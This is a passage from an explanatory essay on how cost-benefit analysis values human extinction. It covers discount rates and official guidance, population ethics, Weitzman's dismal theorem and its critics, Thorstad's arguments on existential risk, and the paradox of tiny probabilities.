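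Sunstein describes a second conception of irreversibility, the loss of something unique, which option value doesn't capture. People who mourn a lost species of tiger or elephant have this kind of loss in mind, and they object to measuring it in money much as Anderson objects to pricing lives. Sunstein does not conclude that such a loss is infinitely bad, and he says that this conception recommends no particular policy. But it challenges using any single figure for F, because doing so means measuring the end of every human practice and relationship in the same units as a year's extra income.

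Even someone who accepts the common measure should worry about who sets the figure. People who wait can also learn how much they value the thing at risk. Officials who preserve a forest because they value it highly leave later generations free to disagree and cut it down, but if officials set F too low and extinction follows, nobody will be alive to revise it.

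## How should future generations be counted?

Most of the people whose lives would make up F have not been born. They have no money and nobody can survey them, so their willingness to pay is zero. A cost-benefit analysis can include their interests only if living people would pay something for their sake, or if the analyst adopts a moral premise about whom to count. Adding even one unborn generation nearly doubled the best level of spending in Jones's model.

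Counting future generations requires deciding how much weight to give a later person's welfare relative to a living person's, and whether it is a loss if the later person never exists. Economists have written mostly about the weight, which they set with a discount rate.

### What a discount rate contains

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which analysts reduce later benefits and costs when they compare them with present ones. Economists usually build it from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who worked out the theory in 1928:

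r = δ + γ·g.

Here r is the discount rate, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and γ, as in Jones's model, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as consumption rises. In earlier formulas δ was the risk of extinction, but here it is pure time preference, the practice of giving later welfare less weight only because it is later.

Suppose that consumption grows by 2% a year and γ is 1. People will be 2% richer next year, so an extra dollar will add about 2% less to their welfare than it would today. If the analyst also gives next year's welfare 1% less weight for pure time preference, which doesn't depend on wealth, a dollar next year is worth about 3% less than a dollar now. The growth term gives more weight to a dollar now because present people are poorer, and it would turn negative if later people were going to be poorer than we are.

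The table shows how much deaths 200 years from now count at several discount rates, if each death has the same dollar value before discounting as a death today.

| Yearly discount rate | Deaths in 200 years that count as one today |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 20 |
| 2% | 52 |
| 3% | 369 |
| 7% | 753,000 |

The figure of 369 is larger than the formula justifies. After 200 years of 2% growth, people would be 52 times as rich, and richer people pay more for safety. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, preventing each of those deaths is worth 52 times as many dollars, and about seven of them count as much as one death today. In Jones-Lee's formula, the smaller value of an extra dollar to richer people raises the VSL by as much as the growth term lowers the present value of a dollar, so the two effects cancel and only pure time preference is left. An analyst who applies the full 3% to a fixed VSL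 is in effect valuing future people's lives less because those people will be rich.

### The case against pure time preference

In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that governments should not discount welfare for time at all. Nobody thinks an injury matters less because it happens a thousand miles away, and they saw no better reason to care less about one that happens in a thousand months. They accepted that later effects often deserve less weight for other reasons, but wanted analysts to count those reasons directly. For example, forecasts of the distant future are often wrong, so an analyst can give a doubtful effect a lower probability. A yearly discount would shrink all later effects, including those that are nearly certain.

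In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit had already discussed accidental deaths from escaped radiation. Economists might answer that a small sum invested today would grow enough to compensate the victims. But someone would have to set up the fund and leave it alone for centuries, and even then it could not compensate the people who died.

Mogensen writes in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that moral philosophers broadly agree that the rate of pure time preference should be zero. He suggests that they may have overlooked agent-relative reasons, which a person has because of his own relationship to the people affected. A father may save his daughter before a stranger, and a generation could perhaps favour its children over its remote descendants in the same way. Parfit had objected to this idea that being closer to some people doesn't entitle anyone to discount grave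 harms to others. He also argued that the discount should level off, because descendants 300 years away are already strangers and those 600 years away are hardly more so. A constant yearly rate instead keeps cutting their weight towards zero.

Mogensen thinks the idea survives both objections. The objection about grave harms is decisive against a company that buries leaking waste, but it is weaker when the question is how much living people must give up so that later generations exist at all. The objection about levelling off is harder to answer for anyone who wants to use a single rate for centuries.

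Some economists reject a zero discount rate because it would require too much sacrifice. Over 10,000 years, a gain of 0.001 units of welfare a year adds up to 10 units, so without discounting a generation should give up 9 units to provide it. Cowen and Parfit replied that if there is a limit to what one generation must sacrifice, governments should adopt that limit openly. Discounting is a poor substitute because it reduces the weight of future benefits by the same percentage whether the sacrifice required is trivial or severe.

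A third defence starts from the chance that the future won't turn out as the analyst's model assumes. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a positive discount rate on this ground, though its rates tend to be lower than those economists infer from people's behaviour. If there is a 1% chance each year that humanity ends, humanity can expect to last about 100 more years, and discounting later welfare by 1% a year allows for this. But a policy against extinction changes that chance. If it permanently halves the chance to 0.5%, the expected future doubles to about 200 years. An analyst who still discounts for a 1% risk will count only half of those years.

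### The rates in official guidance

American agencies have used different discount rates under recent administrations. From 2003, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructed them in Circular A-4 to calculate a rule's results at both 3% and 7%. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* describes the 3% as society's rate of time preference and the 7% as the average pre-tax return on private capital. OMB replaced both rates with 2% in November 2023, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*.

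President Trump then signed an executive order requiring OMB to revoke the new circular and reinstate the old one (Federal Register, 2025). The prescribed rates for regulations are therefore 3% and 7% again, though the 2003 circular lets agencies add a calculation at a lower positive rate when a rule affects later generations. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also brought back the 1992 guidance on federal programmes, which uses 7%. The separate rates OMB published in March 2026 apply to leases and cost-effectiveness studies, not to regulations or public investment (OMB, 2026). EDGI, an environmental research network, objects in *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that nearly ten months after the return to the old circular, nobody had peer-reviewed the change.

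The British Treasury derived its standard discount rate from Ramsey's formula in 2003, and its manual still used that rate in 2022. The rate of 3.5% is the sum of two percentage points for growth (2% growth with γ at 1), half a point for pure time preference, and one point for the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out a policy's benefits. It applies for 30 years, then falls in steps to 1% after 300 years. For effects on life and health, the Treasury leaves out the growth term and starts at 1.5%, which fits the argument that growth shouldn't reduce the weight of a death. An official appraising a measure against extinction would still have to reduce the one-point catastrophe allowance by whatever part of that risk the measure removes.

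### Kent's ten million

These fractions of a percentage point matter far more for extinction than for arsenic. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, showed what is at stake in a paper on the Long Island collider that he first posted in 2000. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, takes a world of 10 billion people, in round numbers, who each live for 100 years. He supposes that humanity keeps this population and today's quality of life for the billion years that the Earth has left:

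10¹⁰ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁷ lives.

The destruction of the Earth would therefore mean the loss of ten million times as many lives as killing everyone now alive. One group of physicists had calculated that the chance of a catastrophe during the collider's ten-year run was below 1 in 50 million. Kent pointed out that, with six billion people alive at the time, this still allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. If his figure of 10¹⁷ lives is used instead, it allows for up to two billion. The physicists' figure was an upper limit, and the true risk may well have been zero.

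Kent also worked out what risk would be acceptable. British guidelines on nuclear waste tolerated at most about a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of killing a handful of people. To be consistent, he argued, nobody should accept a yearly chance of killing everyone above 10⁻¹⁵, or 10⁻²² if future lives count. No scientific argument could establish a risk that low, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be vastly greater. A regulator who adopted the second limit would have to forbid any experiment that raised a coherent worry, however far-fetched.

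The multiple of ten million depends on humanity surviving as long as the Earth does. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000 and humanity otherwise ends fairly soon, the multiple falls to roughly ten thousand. Kent left out the settlement of other planets, which could raise the multiple without obvious limit. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised such estimates for neglecting the other dangers that later generations would face.

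Pure time preference reduces the number much more. At a constant rate δ, a very long future at today's level of welfare is worth about 1/δ years of present welfare.

| Pure time preference per year | Value of the next billion years, in years of present welfare | Future lives counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 10¹⁷ |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 billion |
| 0.5% | 200 | 20 billion |
| 1% | 100 | 10 billion |

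At a discount rate of 1% a year, all later generations count for about as much as 10 billion lifetimes today, and the factor of ten million disappears. Kent himself saw no good reason to favour an unknown person alive today over an unknown person born later. He noted that the nuclear waste guidelines protected people living at any time in the future at least as much as people living now, so some British officials were discounting later lives while others refused to.

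### Whether it is a loss if people never exist

The waste guidelines protect people who will be alive when the waste leaks. After an extinction there would be no such people, and Kent conceded that it was hard to say who would be harmed by the loss of future lives.

On the total view, an outcome is better the larger the sum of welfare in it, so adding happy lives is good, and their absence can be a loss even if no particular person is harmed. Almost all of the harm of extinction is then the absence of later generations. The main difficulty is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose 10 billion people each have 6 units of welfare, the present level in the earlier examples, for a total of 60 billion. A trillion people with 0.1 units each would have a total of 100 billion. On the total view, the second world is better, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Some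 philosophers accept this because they think intuitions about such large numbers are unreliable, but a government that relied on the total view would commit its citizens to a conclusion that most of them probably find absurd.

On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction is then terrible because it kills eight billion people, and the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss. This fits the usual practice of adding up what living people would pay to stay alive. But the view gives the wrong answer about people who do come to exist. A major energy policy changes where people work and whom they meet, and hence which children they have, so after 200 years almost everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed without it. Suppose that a country chooses a careless method of burying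 nuclear waste, and a leak two centuries later kills thousands of people at the age of 40. If the country had chosen the safe method, those people would never have been born. They had lives worth living, so the careless choice was worse for nobody, and the person-affecting view implies that its outcome was no worse.

A related idea is that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. He finds it attractive, but argued against it in *Weighing Lives* (2004). A defender of neutrality has to say that the worlds with and without the extra person are not equally good either. If they were, a world where a child has a welfare of 2 and a world where the same child has a welfare of 4 would both be exactly as good as a world without the child, and therefore as good as each other, when the second is plainly better. An example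 with a woman called Ann shows the problem with neutrality.

| | Ann's welfare | Child's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No child | 6 | – |
| A child, with Ann unaffected | 6 | 2 |
| A child who is better off, at Ann's expense | 5 | 4 |

The last outcome is better than the middle one, since the same two people exist in both and their total welfare is higher and more evenly shared. Neutrality implies that the middle outcome is not worse than having no child. The last outcome is therefore not worse than having no child either, because if it were, the middle outcome would be worse too. Yet Ann has one unit less welfare in the last outcome than she would with no child, so adding the child, which was supposed to be neutral, has cancelled a real harm. Applied to whole populations, the same reasoning could stop an official from calling a disaster bad if more births happened to follow it.

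Broome concludes that there is some level of welfare above which an extra life makes the world better and below which it makes the world worse, but he has difficulty deciding where to set it. Setting it at zero gives the total view again, with its trillion people. If it is set at 3, a future full of people who have a welfare of 2 and are glad to be alive makes the world worse, which counts in favour of extinction. An official could not work out which level to use from the wage studies or the surveys.

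### Knutsson's objection to some ways of preventing extinction

The total view and Broome's view both imply that preventing extinction is good for the sake of later people, if their lives go well enough. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2025) argues in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that some measures taken for that reason are morally problematic, basing his argument on the ethics of imposing risks.

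1. It is especially wrong to expose someone to a risk of great harm if he hasn't consented and someone else gets the benefit.
2. It is worse still if the benefit is "pure", meaning that it doesn't reduce anything bad. A driver may put pedestrians at slightly greater risk to get an injured person to hospital, but not to increase a passenger's pleasure.
3. If humanity continues, some future people may suffer terribly, possibly on a far larger scale than anyone has suffered so far. They can't consent.
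4. The people who would flourish in a good future are mostly not the people who would suffer in a bad one. Pursuing the good future therefore exposes some people to extreme harm for the benefit of others.
5. Happy lives that would not otherwise have existed are a pure benefit, because nobody is deprived if they never begin. Knutsson sees nothing bad about a lifeless planet.

He concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should generally limit themselves to measures that also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least don't increase it. His examples include preventing great wars and some AI safety mechanisms.

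Knutsson would treat an extinction that killed everyone against their will like any other mass death, and count ten billion deaths as worse than ten million. This limits his argument, since saving eight billion living people is not a pure benefit. He thinks it somewhat selfish for a generation to save itself if that exposes later people to great harm. But the same complaint would apply to a village that vaccinated its children, who will grow up and have children, some of whom will suffer. The argument is more persuasive against projects whose only purpose is to create more people, such as settling other planets.

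The fifth step also depends on a moral premise from outside the ethics of risk, about how to weigh suffering against happiness. Supporters of the total view will say that a future with 99 good lives for every terrible one is well worth having, and that nobody in it could have consented to the good lives either. Knutsson answers that larger benefits to others are not enough to justify exposing people to extreme suffering without their consent. People can reject that premise and still accept everything else he says about consent.

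### Paying for the sake of the far future

Officials have to set policy before philosophers agree on these questions. Shulman and Thornley propose that democratic governments should not base policy on the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Many citizens reject the premise, and it would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk, a policy no democratic government could keep for long. A government that acted on the premise might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from dangerous technologies. It might also cut pensions and medical care to fund underground colonies whose residents were permanently isolated from the rest of the world.

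Shulman and Thornley would add citizens' "altruistic willingness to pay" to the ordinary cost-benefit analysis, meaning the amount citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. This would matter mainly for projects that do little for people now alive, such as shelters from which a small group of survivors could rebuild civilisation. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on these projects.

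There are precedents for counting what people would pay to benefit others. When the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to buildings, it noted that the benefits would exceed the costs if people who don't use wheelchairs were willing to pay even pennies each for the sake of those who do. Economists often leave such sums out, because someone who cares about his neighbours cares about what a policy costs them as well as what they gain, and the two tend to cancel. Shulman and Thornley reply that this doesn't apply to the far future, since later generations will not pay for the shelters.

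They expect this policy to lower the risk of extinction by almost as much as one that gave future people full weight, because each further measure achieves less than the one before. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus escapes and a 10% chance that an escaped virus ends civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would remove half a percentage point. If a monitoring system had already halved the second, they would remove only a quarter of a point. The argument is plausible for the United States, because it has enough people at risk for the cheaper measures to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Far fewer measures would pass in a country with a fifth of the population and a lower VSL if it acted alone, so the difference between the two policies would be larger.

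The proposal answers Ewald's objection better than most of the alternatives, because citizens make the moral judgement instead of an economist. But it measures how generous they are, not how much is at stake. People who struggle to compare small risks to their own lives are unlikely to distinguish 100 billion future lives from 10¹⁷. The $5 is also only an illustration. Suppose the $1.65 billion lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 1 million. On Kent's figures, it would save 100 billion lives on average, at less than two cents each. Someone who holds the total view will think it absurd to spend no more, while someone with a person-affecting view may think the money wasted.

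This kind of generosity is also easy to change. Kent suggested asking people whether it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost everyone did. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad in this way. The figure was 50% among people prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Shulman and Thornley find this encouraging because they want people who care about the far future to persuade their fellow citizens. It also means that an agency could double its estimate of public concern by adding a sentence to the questionnaire.

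Governments have sometimes been right to act before most voters were willing to pay for it, as some did when they abolished slavery. Shulman and Thornley still want advocates for the future to accept the limit citizens set, partly out of respect for those citizens' preferences. They also fear that people who expected to bear heavy burdens for distant generations would not trust such advocates with power, even to carry out the measures that protect the living.

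## What happens when there is no limit to the harm or to the number of future people?

Even Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives is a finite number, so an analyst can still weigh their loss against the cost of a precaution. But some calculations give an infinite loss, and then even a tiny probability of catastrophe outweighs any finite cost. This can happen if there is no limit to how much worse a catastrophe can make people's lives, or to how many people would otherwise have lived later. Economists have mostly studied unlimited harm, with climate change as their example, while philosophers have mostly studied unlimited numbers of people.

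### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known argument for an infinite loss is the dismal theorem, which the economist Martin Weitzman presented in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). A simple version goes as follows.

1. Set consumption per person today at 1, and let C be its level in about two centuries, after subtracting all damage. Suppose that the growth between now and then, measured by the logarithm of C, follows a bell curve with spread s.
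2. Nobody knows s. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, so the true spread may be much larger than the estimate.
3. Averaging over the possible values of s gives a curve with a fat tail, on which extreme outcomes become unlikely only slowly as they become more extreme. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data turns it back into a bell curve.
4. An extra unit of consumption is worth 1/C^γ, where γ measures how quickly it loses value as people get richer. This rises without limit as C approaches zero.
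5. To find what a guaranteed extra unit of later consumption is worth today, average 1/C^γ over everything that might happen. Far out in the tail, the value of the extra unit grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the average is infinite. If γ is above 1, the expected loss of welfare is infinite too.

The table illustrates this with γ = 2. Both curves give a 1 in 100 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of its present level or lower.

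| Consumption falls to | Chance with a fat tail | Value of one more unit | Chance × value, fat tail | Chance × value, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 1 | Below 10⁻¹² |
| 1/100 million | 1 in 100 billion | 10¹⁶ | 100,000 | Below 10⁻⁶⁰ |

With the fat tail, the product falls at first and then rises, so an analyst who stopped at the second row would think that worse outcomes hardly matter. More data would make the rise begin further down the table but would not prevent it.

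Data about ordinary outcomes can't easily show which curve is right. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted one fat-tailed and one thin-tailed curve to estimates of how much the Earth would eventually warm if greenhouse gases doubled. Both gave a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. But the chance of at least 10°C was 1.4% on the fat-tailed curve and about 1 in 1.4 million, or 20,000 times lower, on the thin-tailed curve.

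A fat tail for temperature makes little difference unless extreme warming also does extreme damage. Weitzman complained that a standard formula put the damage from 10°C of warming at only 19% of output. A loss of that size two centuries from now would be equivalent to the economy growing by 1.9% a year until then instead of 2%.

### A finite value for survival

Weitzman got a finite answer by assuming that people die if consumption falls below some floor, and that death is a finite loss. He derived the floor from a "VSL-like parameter", λ, the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. When γ is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption. If λ is also 6, the floor is one seventh of present consumption and the utility curve is 7 − 1/c, as in the earlier examples.

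| λ | Floor, as a share of present consumption | Value of one more unit at the floor | Value today of a guaranteed later unit, from a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% | 49 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1% | About 10,000 | About 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | About 1 million | About 1,000 |

Raising λ from 100 to 1,000 makes the last figure a hundred times larger. Weitzman took 100 as a rough value for an ordinary statistical life and suggested that the value for civilisation should be much higher. He admitted that the analysis is "distressingly dependent" on a number nobody knows. The gap between 6 and 100 comes largely from a difference in units, since the earlier examples measured consumption over a lifetime and Weitzman's 100 is a multiple of one year's consumption.

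The wage studies can't determine λ because they measure how much extra pay workers want for accepting an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of dying in a society that will continue after their deaths. Weitzman needed the value of the society itself.

### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem applies to fewer cases than Weitzman suggested, because its conditions fail in a wide range of uncertain situations. In a draft the next year, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected first to the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 to the power of a million. No society behaves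 like this, and Nordhaus proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

He also pointed out that the theorem does not include policy. If no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they are equally bad under every policy, so the government can ignore them when choosing between policies. For example, the possibility of an asteroid too large to deflect is no reason to spend more on deflection.

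Nordhaus estimated how fat the tail is using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half over a decade were surprisingly common, at 1.1% of cases. He then estimated the tail's exponent, which is larger when the chance of a disaster shrinks faster as its size grows. He got 4.22 for all disasters and 2.36 for falls of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a typical value, he calculated that the theorem would hold only if γ were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

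This evidence is weaker than it looks. On the usual definition of the exponent, a γ of 3 is enough to make the average value of an extra unit infinite, and the threshold for an infinite loss of welfare is 4. With the exponent for the worst disasters, these thresholds drop to about 2.4 and 3.4, and Jones's calculations for AI include a γ of 3. Every country in the data could also trade with others that had not collapsed, which would not be true in a global catastrophe. Nordhaus wrote that climate change might not be the dismal event but that other dangers, including asteroids and "robotic enslavement", might be.

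Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), argued that it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit of consumption to rise without limit. If that value has a limit, its average is finite however fat the tail, and a thin-tailed curve can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. For example, Weitzman's figures for greenhouse gases at 800 parts per million give a 42% chance of at least 5°C of warming under the thin-tailed curve and 38% under the fat-tailed curve. The fat-tailed curve gives larger probabilities only at higher temperatures. If 5°C were already about as bad as things could get, the thin-tailed curve would therefore be the stronger reason to act.

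Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that the loss should be finite, but this doesn't remove the sensitivity to λ. Weitzman's better argument works even with a finite loss. He imagined a homeowner with two equally credible advisers, only one of whom recommends fire insurance, and asked whether the owner should toss a coin. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, adds numbers to the example. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000, the owner has 60% confidence in the first, and a $200 policy pays $500,000. An owner who followed only the more credible adviser would value the policy at $50 and refuse it. Weighting both estimates by the owner's confidence makes it worth about $230, so the owner should buy it. A government can treat disagreement about AI in the same way if the amount at stake is finite.

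For extinction, the VSL already implies a finite loss for each person. In the earlier example, each death is a loss of 6 units of welfare, and nobody is left to live on a ten-thousandth of present consumption. (Capping each person's loss at the loss from death assumes that nothing is worse than death, which Knutsson, who worries about extreme suffering, would reject.) An infinite loss from extinction must therefore come from the number of people.

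### How many centuries are left

Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. It survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of centuries that people survive:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

The table assumes 10 billion lives a century and $10 million a life, with no discounting. The last column gives the value of lowering this century's risk by 1 in a million while leaving later risks unchanged.

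| Risk per century | Expected centuries survived | Expected lives | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 40 billion | $500 billion |
| 1% | 99 | 990 billion | $10 trillion |
| 0.1% | 999 | About 10 trillion | $100 trillion |

An analyst who counted only the eight billion people now alive would value the same cut at $80 billion. Counting everyone who might ever live therefore multiplies the value by 125 if the risk is 1% a century, but only by about 6 if it is 20%.

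*High risk, low reward*, by David Thorstad, argues that if the risk of extinction is high in every century, preventing extinction in this one probably only postpones it a little. This is awkward for people who think extinction is both very likely and astronomically important to prevent. In Thorstad's model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, and eliminating it is worth only one century. He accepts the total view for the sake of argument, so his objection does not depend on giving future people less weight.

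Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this to published estimates. Bostrom supposed that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ more lives over a billion years, and calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one-millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million of them on average. The arithmetic is correct only if the cut applies to the total risk over the billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction would have to stay below about 2 in a million in every century. People alive today might lower the risk for this century, but they have little control over the ten million centuries after it.

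Thorstad also reworks a study of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut the risk from engineered diseases by 1%. On the most favourable of the study's three models, the programme would cost between $0.13 and $5 for each year of life saved. Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20% per century and a programme that works only in this century, which raises the cost to between $250 and $1,000. He compares this with about $100 for the best health charities in poor countries. That comparison is right for a donor, but a government that pays £70,000 for a year in good health would still find $1,000 cheap. On the least favourable model, the cost reaches $3.1 million per year of life, which would also fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

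The number of people per century may also fall. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women eventually have 1.66 children on average. Births then dwindle, and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. If there are 30 billion future people, the benefit to them of the 1 in a million cut in risk is worth about $300 billion. It would be unusual for the birth rate to stay the same for centuries, but it would also be unusual for the population to stay at the maximum the Earth can support, as the larger estimates assume.

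### Risks that fall

The usual reply to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they are powerful enough to destroy themselves but not yet wise enough to avoid it. Suppose that the risk is 20% in this century and the next, then drops permanently to 0.1%. Lowering this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth 16 centuries of human life by the formula in *High risk, low reward*, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20%. The 1 in a million cut is worth about $80 trillion. But if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the 16 centuries fall to 2.8, and if it lasts fifty, to about 0.1, because humanity would probably not survive to reach the safe period.

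*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) gives an economic argument that the risk will fall. In its model, consumption raises the risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive, so they move workers and scientists into safety. Under moderate assumptions, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero, even though people in the model care little about the distant future. But if growth raises the risk much faster than safety spending lowers it, and research has sharply diminishing returns, catastrophe is unavoidable in the long run.

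Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that it applies to the largest risks. AI and engineered diseases become more dangerous because technology advances, not because people consume more, and safety research relies on the same technology. For example, a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model's favourable result also requires countries to spend the best amount on safety, but each has an incentive to let others pay. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. Someone who believes this should put a much higher value on developing AI safely, but needs a reason to expect such a system to keep the risk low for thousands of centuries.

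If the risk of extinction falls fast enough, the expected number of centuries humanity survives is infinite. Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and halves in each one after that. Humanity then has about a 65% chance of never going extinct, which is enough to make the expected number infinite. The expected number can be infinite even if extinction is certain in the end. Suppose instead that the risk is 1/5 in this century, 1/6 in the next, then 1/7, and so on. The chance of surviving n centuries is 4/(n + 4), which approaches zero, but the expected number of centuries is the sum of these chances, which grows without limit.

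Both sums are infinite, but over the billion years that the Earth will remain habitable, the halving risk gives about 6.5 million expected centuries and the slowly falling risk gives only 58. The rest of the second sum comes from after the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Before reporting that a total is infinite, an analyst should therefore check how much of it comes from a period when people could exist.

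### Comparing infinite futures

Suppose that one policy raises the chance of an endless good future from 10% to 20%, and another raises it from 10% to 10.0001%. The first is plainly better, but both have infinite expected welfare, as does doing nothing, because any fraction of infinity is still infinity.

Rendall shows that the same problem would make a truly infinite loss useless as a guide to policy. Burning as much fossil fuel as possible might end civilisation, but it might also provoke voters into electing a government that saves it. Cutting emissions might prevent catastrophe, or might conceivably cause a depression and then a nuclear war. Each of these outcomes has some probability, so both policies have infinite expected benefits and infinite expected losses. Pascal's argument for believing in God faces the same old objection, since any act has some chance of leading to heaven. If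 the stakes are finite, the problem disappears, because the likelier effects then count for more.

Economists who study endless growth often use the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals of expected welfare, added up century by century, instead of final sums. One policy is better than another if, from some century onwards, its running total is always higher. By this criterion, the 20% policy is better than the 10.0001% policy, and a future in which everyone has a welfare of 7 is better than one in which everyone has 6.

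The criterion leaves some choices undecided. If one policy gives welfare of 7, 4, 8, 4, 8, 4 and so on in successive centuries, and the other always gives 6, the lead in total welfare changes every century and neither policy stays ahead. The order of the centuries also affects the ranking. An endless future in which every second century is good beats one in which only every third century is. Yet both contain infinitely many good centuries and infinitely many bad ones, so one is a rearrangement of the other. People who think it makes no moral difference when someone lives have to explain why rearranging the centuries should matter.

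The overtaking criterion also doesn't stop a tiny chance of an endless future from outweighing everything else. Suppose a health programme would certainly save a million lives, and a research project would raise the chance of an endless future with 10 billion lives a century by 1 in 10²⁸. The project overtakes the programme after about 10²⁴ centuries, so it ranks higher under the criterion. In a model of space settlement that Thorstad discusses, the philosopher Christian Tarsney assumes that the universe becomes unfriendly to human life after about 10¹² centuries, long before the project would overtake the programme.

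Thorstad notes that people could only ever reach a finite amount of space, which may rule out infinite value. But finite numbers can be large enough to cause the same problem. He cites an estimate that 10³⁶ people could live in the Milky Way. With a 1 in 10²⁸ chance of securing those lives, the research project would save 100 million lives on average and would still beat the health programme. Allowing for a 1% risk in every century cuts the expected number of lives to about 10²⁷. The project would then need a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance to do as well, which is still far too small for anyone to estimate.

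### Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma

Preferring the research project is an example of fanaticism, which means choosing a tiny chance of a vast enough good over any certain modest good. Most people think a decision rule that leads to fanaticism must be wrong, but the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid.

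In their example, someone who is about to die has a ticket for one more year of happy life. She can swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving her ten years, which seems well worth the small risk. She can then swap that for a ticket with ten times as many years and 99.9% of the previous probability, and so on. Each swap looks as good as the one before. After 50,000 swaps, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but its chance of working is only about 1 in 5 × 10²¹, so she will almost certainly die that night.

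There are only three ways to respond, and each has an unattractive result.

- She can accept every swap. This is reckless, because she gives up a certain good for practically no chance of a better one.
- She can refuse a swap somewhere. This is timid, because at that point she turns down an increase in the prize, however enormous, to avoid a very small extra risk of getting nothing.
- She can hold that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. Her preferences then give her no stable way to choose among the whole set.

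Cost-benefit analysis is reckless in this sense when it includes future people at a fixed value, because it then adds up expected lives. Avoiding recklessness means accepting one of the other two results.

### What it costs to set a limit

One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how much value any number of lives can have. The utility curve 7 − 1/c already has a limit for each person, but adding up people can still take the total as high as you like. Suppose instead that N lives together have a value of

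N / (1 + N/10¹²),

which can never exceed the value that a trillion lives would have if each counted fully. The research project's 1 in 10²⁸ chance of 10³⁶ lives is then worth almost nothing, and the health programme wins easily.

But a world that was sure to contain 100 trillion good lives would be so close to the limit that no gain could justify even a 1% risk of losing them all. The loss of ten billion lives from such a world would count as only about a million. The value of saving someone today would also depend on how many people lived in the past. If past lives count towards the total, and archaeologists discovered that 200 billion people have lived so far rather than about 100 billion, each life saved now would be worth about 16% less. Leaving out past lives avoids this, but then the value of a life depends on when the counting starts.

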